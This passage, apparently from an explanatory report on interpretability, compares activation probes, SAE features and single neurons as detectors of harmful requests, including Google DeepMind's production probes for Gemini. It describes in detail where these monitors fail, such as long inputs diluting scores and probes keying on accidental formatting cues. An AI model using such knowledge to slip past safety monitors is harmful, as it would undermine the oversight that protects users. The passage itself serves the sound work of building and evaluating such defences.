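Neel Nanda, who objects to the essay's loose definition of a single meaning, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK. Goodfire responds partly by changing the question. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why things share a neuron, and the companion paper replaces "one meaning" with a small number of modes. The revised claim is easier to test, since a mode is a pattern of connections that others can look for, but also more modest, because a neuron with three modes counts as a success.

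Hindustan Times reports another of Nanda's worries, that even if we can understand part of what a neuron does, it may be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If 320 neurons matter in a layer, they form about 51,000 pairs, and labels for individual neurons, however good, do not describe what the pairs do.

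Cammarata replies, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that understanding builds up as in a crossword, where every solved word limits the answers around it. On this view, mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception, and mistaken labels should be easier to spot because they don't fit their neighbours. Researchers could check this by running the simulation test on many neurons at once, for example by replacing a whole layer's activations with simulated ones and measuring how much of the layer's contribution survives. The 27% shortfall on each neuron could largely cancel out, or the shortfalls could add up until the model no longer works.

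The results also depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen, while a description drawn from ordinary documents covers familiar ones. The post suggests testing the descriptions on random strings of words, invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

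## Detectors for harmful requests

Companies that offer language models to the public try to detect harmful requests, such as those for help breaking into computer systems. They can have a second language model read every request, but this can double the computation if that model is as capable as the first. A small detector that uses the activations the first model already computes adds very little computation. If people label each request as harmful or harmless, researchers can compare the error rates of different kinds of detector on the same requests.

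### The linear probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe detectors that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. The simplest is a linear probe. The researchers run the model on labelled requests and record the residual stream in a middle layer. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations at a request's n tokens, the probe gives each token a score w · x, which is a weighted sum like the Sobel filter's. It then averages the scores and adds a constant b:

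z = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line turns z into p, the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The system raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose after training.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, w is (2, −1), b is −1, and a one-token request has the activations (3, 1). Then z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and p is 0.98. If the request is harmful, the loss is 0.02 and the weights hardly change. If it is harmless, the loss is 4.0, and training moves w away from (3, 1). A trained probe is a single direction, like an SAE feature, but the labels determine that direction.

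### Combining the scores of many tokens

Averaging token scores works for short requests but can miss a harmful passage in a long one. In the invented example below, each token in a harmful passage scores 6, every other token scores −1, and b is zero, so a combined score above zero raises an alarm. The last row is a harmless text in which one token scores 6 by chance.

| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest single token | Highest moving average | Highest average over ten tokens |
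|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, ten of them harmful | 2.5 | 6 | 5.99 | 6 |
| 1,000 tokens, ten of them harmful | −0.93 | 6 | 5.99 | 6 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray score | −0.99 | 6 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The moving average is half the current token's score plus half the previous moving average. It finds the harmful passage in the long text, but a single stray token also triggers it. Taking the highest token score has the same problem, which gets worse as texts get longer. If one ordinary token in 100,000 gets a high score, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens contains about nine of them. Only the average over ten neighbouring tokens gives the correct result in all three rows.

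An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token's score counts in the average. Suppose it counts a harmful token 100 times as much as an ordinary one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten harmful tokens have a total weight of 1,000 against 990 for the rest, and the combined score is 2.5. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same ten have about 0.1% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.99.

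### Rare requests and false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false, as in the search for passages that excite one neuron. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of these. Among a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones, so most of its alarms are false if it also flags more than 90 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
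|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In the first row, catching all 100 harmful requests would barely raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful, which would still be under 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more, but a low rate is hard to measure. At a rate of 0.01%, researchers need about 100,000 harmless requests to see ten false alarms.

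The first row may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer check, but a system that blocked every flagged request would turn away about 111 harmless users for each harmful one.

### Probes compared with SAE features

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and wanted to test whether SAE features did better than simple methods on a practical task. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

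The 4,046 training prompts came mainly from collections of harmful requests (HarmBench) and ordinary instructions (Alpaca). The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

Smith's group expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, because it learns from the labels, and thought SAE features might do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every number in the stream, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to do this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had earlier trained such restricted classifiers, called k-sparse probes, on neurons, varying the number of neurons, k, that a probe could use.

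The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 SAE features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

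Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored 0.002 lower than the probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder therefore loses information that hardly matters for familiar prompts but does matter for unfamiliar ones.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of harmless prompts rank above every harmful one and the rest rank below. The AUROC is then 0.999, but if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, at most about 9% of the alarms can be correct at any threshold.

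### Disagreement about what the result means

Smith's group could not say why the SAE features did worse. The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter, or a sparse probe may use the dictionary's features for accidental patterns as easily as those for harm. Harmful intent also may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever writes the labels. In that case even a perfect autoencoder would not have a small set of features for it.

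The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a similar point in reply to the post. Marks thinks a sparse probe might generalise no better than a linear one even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than testing autoencoders themselves. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

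Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, answered that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAE features if they fail where a linear probe works. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse result but took the large gap as a sign that the features miss the right concepts. Nanda also based the update on failed attempts at other tasks. Marks's argument limits what can be concluded from the result about the features' meanings, but it gives no reason to use them for this task when the linear probe is simpler and better.

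The experiment covered one concept in one model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and under difficult conditions, with few training examples, one label much rarer than the other, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, the method behind the linear probe, under each condition. They did better on some individual datasets, mostly ones with many wrong labels, according to Smith and colleagues. On a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature was about as accurate as the dataset's own labels. Two of the researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that these results were substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

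SAE features had done better in an earlier Anthropic test. In 2024, Bricken's team reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that features had advantages over raw activations in a few situations when they trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons, but they still called raw activations a strong baseline and the simpler choice. According to Smith and colleagues, the features' slight advantage came from taking each feature's highest activation over the whole prompt before training the classifier, which made it more sensitive to evidence scattered through the text. Smith's group gained little from the same step, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's turn already combined that evidence. Kantamneni's group found that probes with attention, which can also combine evidence from many tokens, did as well overall.

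Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, about finding personal information in text, that these comparisons mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data, which may underrate SAE features in practice. That is a reasonable worry about some of the datasets. But Kantamneni's group included noisy labels and changed inputs, and in Smith's experiment the features did worst on changed inputs.

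### Neurons as detectors

Single neurons require neither the large training run that an SAE needs nor the labels that a probe needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested unmodified neurons of open models as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons by the same method they used for steering, which didn't require labeled harmful text.

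These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. A keyword search flags any text that contains a word from a list, so it would flag a news report about a poisoning. Similarity search compares a vector for the whole text with a vector for a description of the harm, and it tends to find texts on the same topic whether or not they are harmful. A neuron deep in the network can respond to a narrower property because its inputs already reflect the context.

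Trained classifiers usually did better than the neurons, which fits the results for SAE features. Using a neuron or an SAE feature means finding an existing unit that comes close to the property, while a probe can combine everything in the stream to fit the labels. Neurons are therefore mainly useful as a first detector for a kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of, and how well they work depends on finding the right one.

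### What labels buy and what they cost

Labels let operators define the property they care about, even if the model has no single unit for it. They also make errors measurable, so operators can set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. However, labelling takes expert time. For Gemini's probes, computer security specialists collected and labelled harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A probe trained on these examples detects harmful requests about computer security, but there is no reason to expect it to detect, say, instructions for making a poison.

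A probe may also learn something that only correlates with the label. Smith's group found that one of the SAE features that best separated their collections of harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The collections also differed in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

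A probe can score well by detecting an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they are questions. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 harmful prompts are all instructions, and 60 of 100 harmless prompts are questions. A rule that labels questions harmless and everything else harmful would classify all the harmful prompts and the 60 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. The usual test on held-out prompts from the same two collections would not reveal the problem, because the rule would do about as well on them. If half the prompts of each kind were questions, the rule would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

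Smith's group removed the formatting differences before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe as much as the SAE features. The probe's 0.999 is therefore partly due to the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also expose such patterns, such as searching ordinary text for the passages that a linear probe scores highest.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes both limits of probes. They need carefully chosen data, and they detect correlations, not causes. The second limit matters less for a detector than for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. A detector could use question marks if they accompanied harmless requests everywhere. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post reports that subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gave directions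 that worked for both classifying and steering, while directions from linear probes worked well only for classifying.

Marks thinks SAE features could help when the right labels are hard to get. In earlier work, his group had a classifier that picked up people's gender along with the property it was meant to predict. The researchers removed the gender features without using data labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, because the effort spent on interpreting features could go into collecting better data.

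### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is harder than separating harmful requests from ordinary instructions, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a student might ask how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers trained the probes only on short inputs, mostly because the activations for very long ones don't fit in the chips' memory, but tested them on long inputs as well. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained entire codebases.

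The probes were compared with three Gemini models that received a written instruction to classify each request. The overall error in the table is a weighted average over all the test sets. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed harmful one.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, long inputs | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | Overall error |
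|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
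| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed nearly every harmful request in a long input. The attention probe did little better, and the moving average found the harmful requests but also raised many false alarms. Using windows of ten tokens solved most of the problem and required no long training examples. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

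Overall error can hide such failures. The plain attention probe missed 88% of harmful long inputs, yet its overall error is lower than Flash-Lite's. Anyone choosing a detector from the last column alone would need to know that almost all the requests it will receive are short.

Flash has a lower listed error than every probe, although according to the paper's text, one of the new probes outperforms all the language models. The differences are small, and the error bars are wide. The main reason to use probes is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower than that of the language-model classifiers.

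At any of these error rates, most alarms would be false. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the probe that uses ten-token windows would raise about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones per million short requests. The false alarm rate may be lower in practice, because the ordinary requests in this test were all about coding, which resembles security work more than most requests do.

Kramár's group therefore combined the two kinds of detector. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and the cases in between go to Flash, a language model. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars again overlap.

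A second check removes many false alarms if the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose that a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate passes its 10,089 alarms from the earlier example to a language model, which recognises 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The language model would confirm 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the final alarms would be correct. It would read only 1% of the traffic. But this assumes that the requests the probe wrongly flags are no harder for the language model than others. That is unlikely for questions about security, since Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless short ones in the tests.

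The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search for better probes. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the best had an overall error of 2.53%. The random starting weights mattered much less than the design. Choosing the best of 100 training runs typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points.

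Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment. Their tests cover only what users send to the model. They leave for later work the question of whether a probe could recognise a harmful answer while the model is still writing it.
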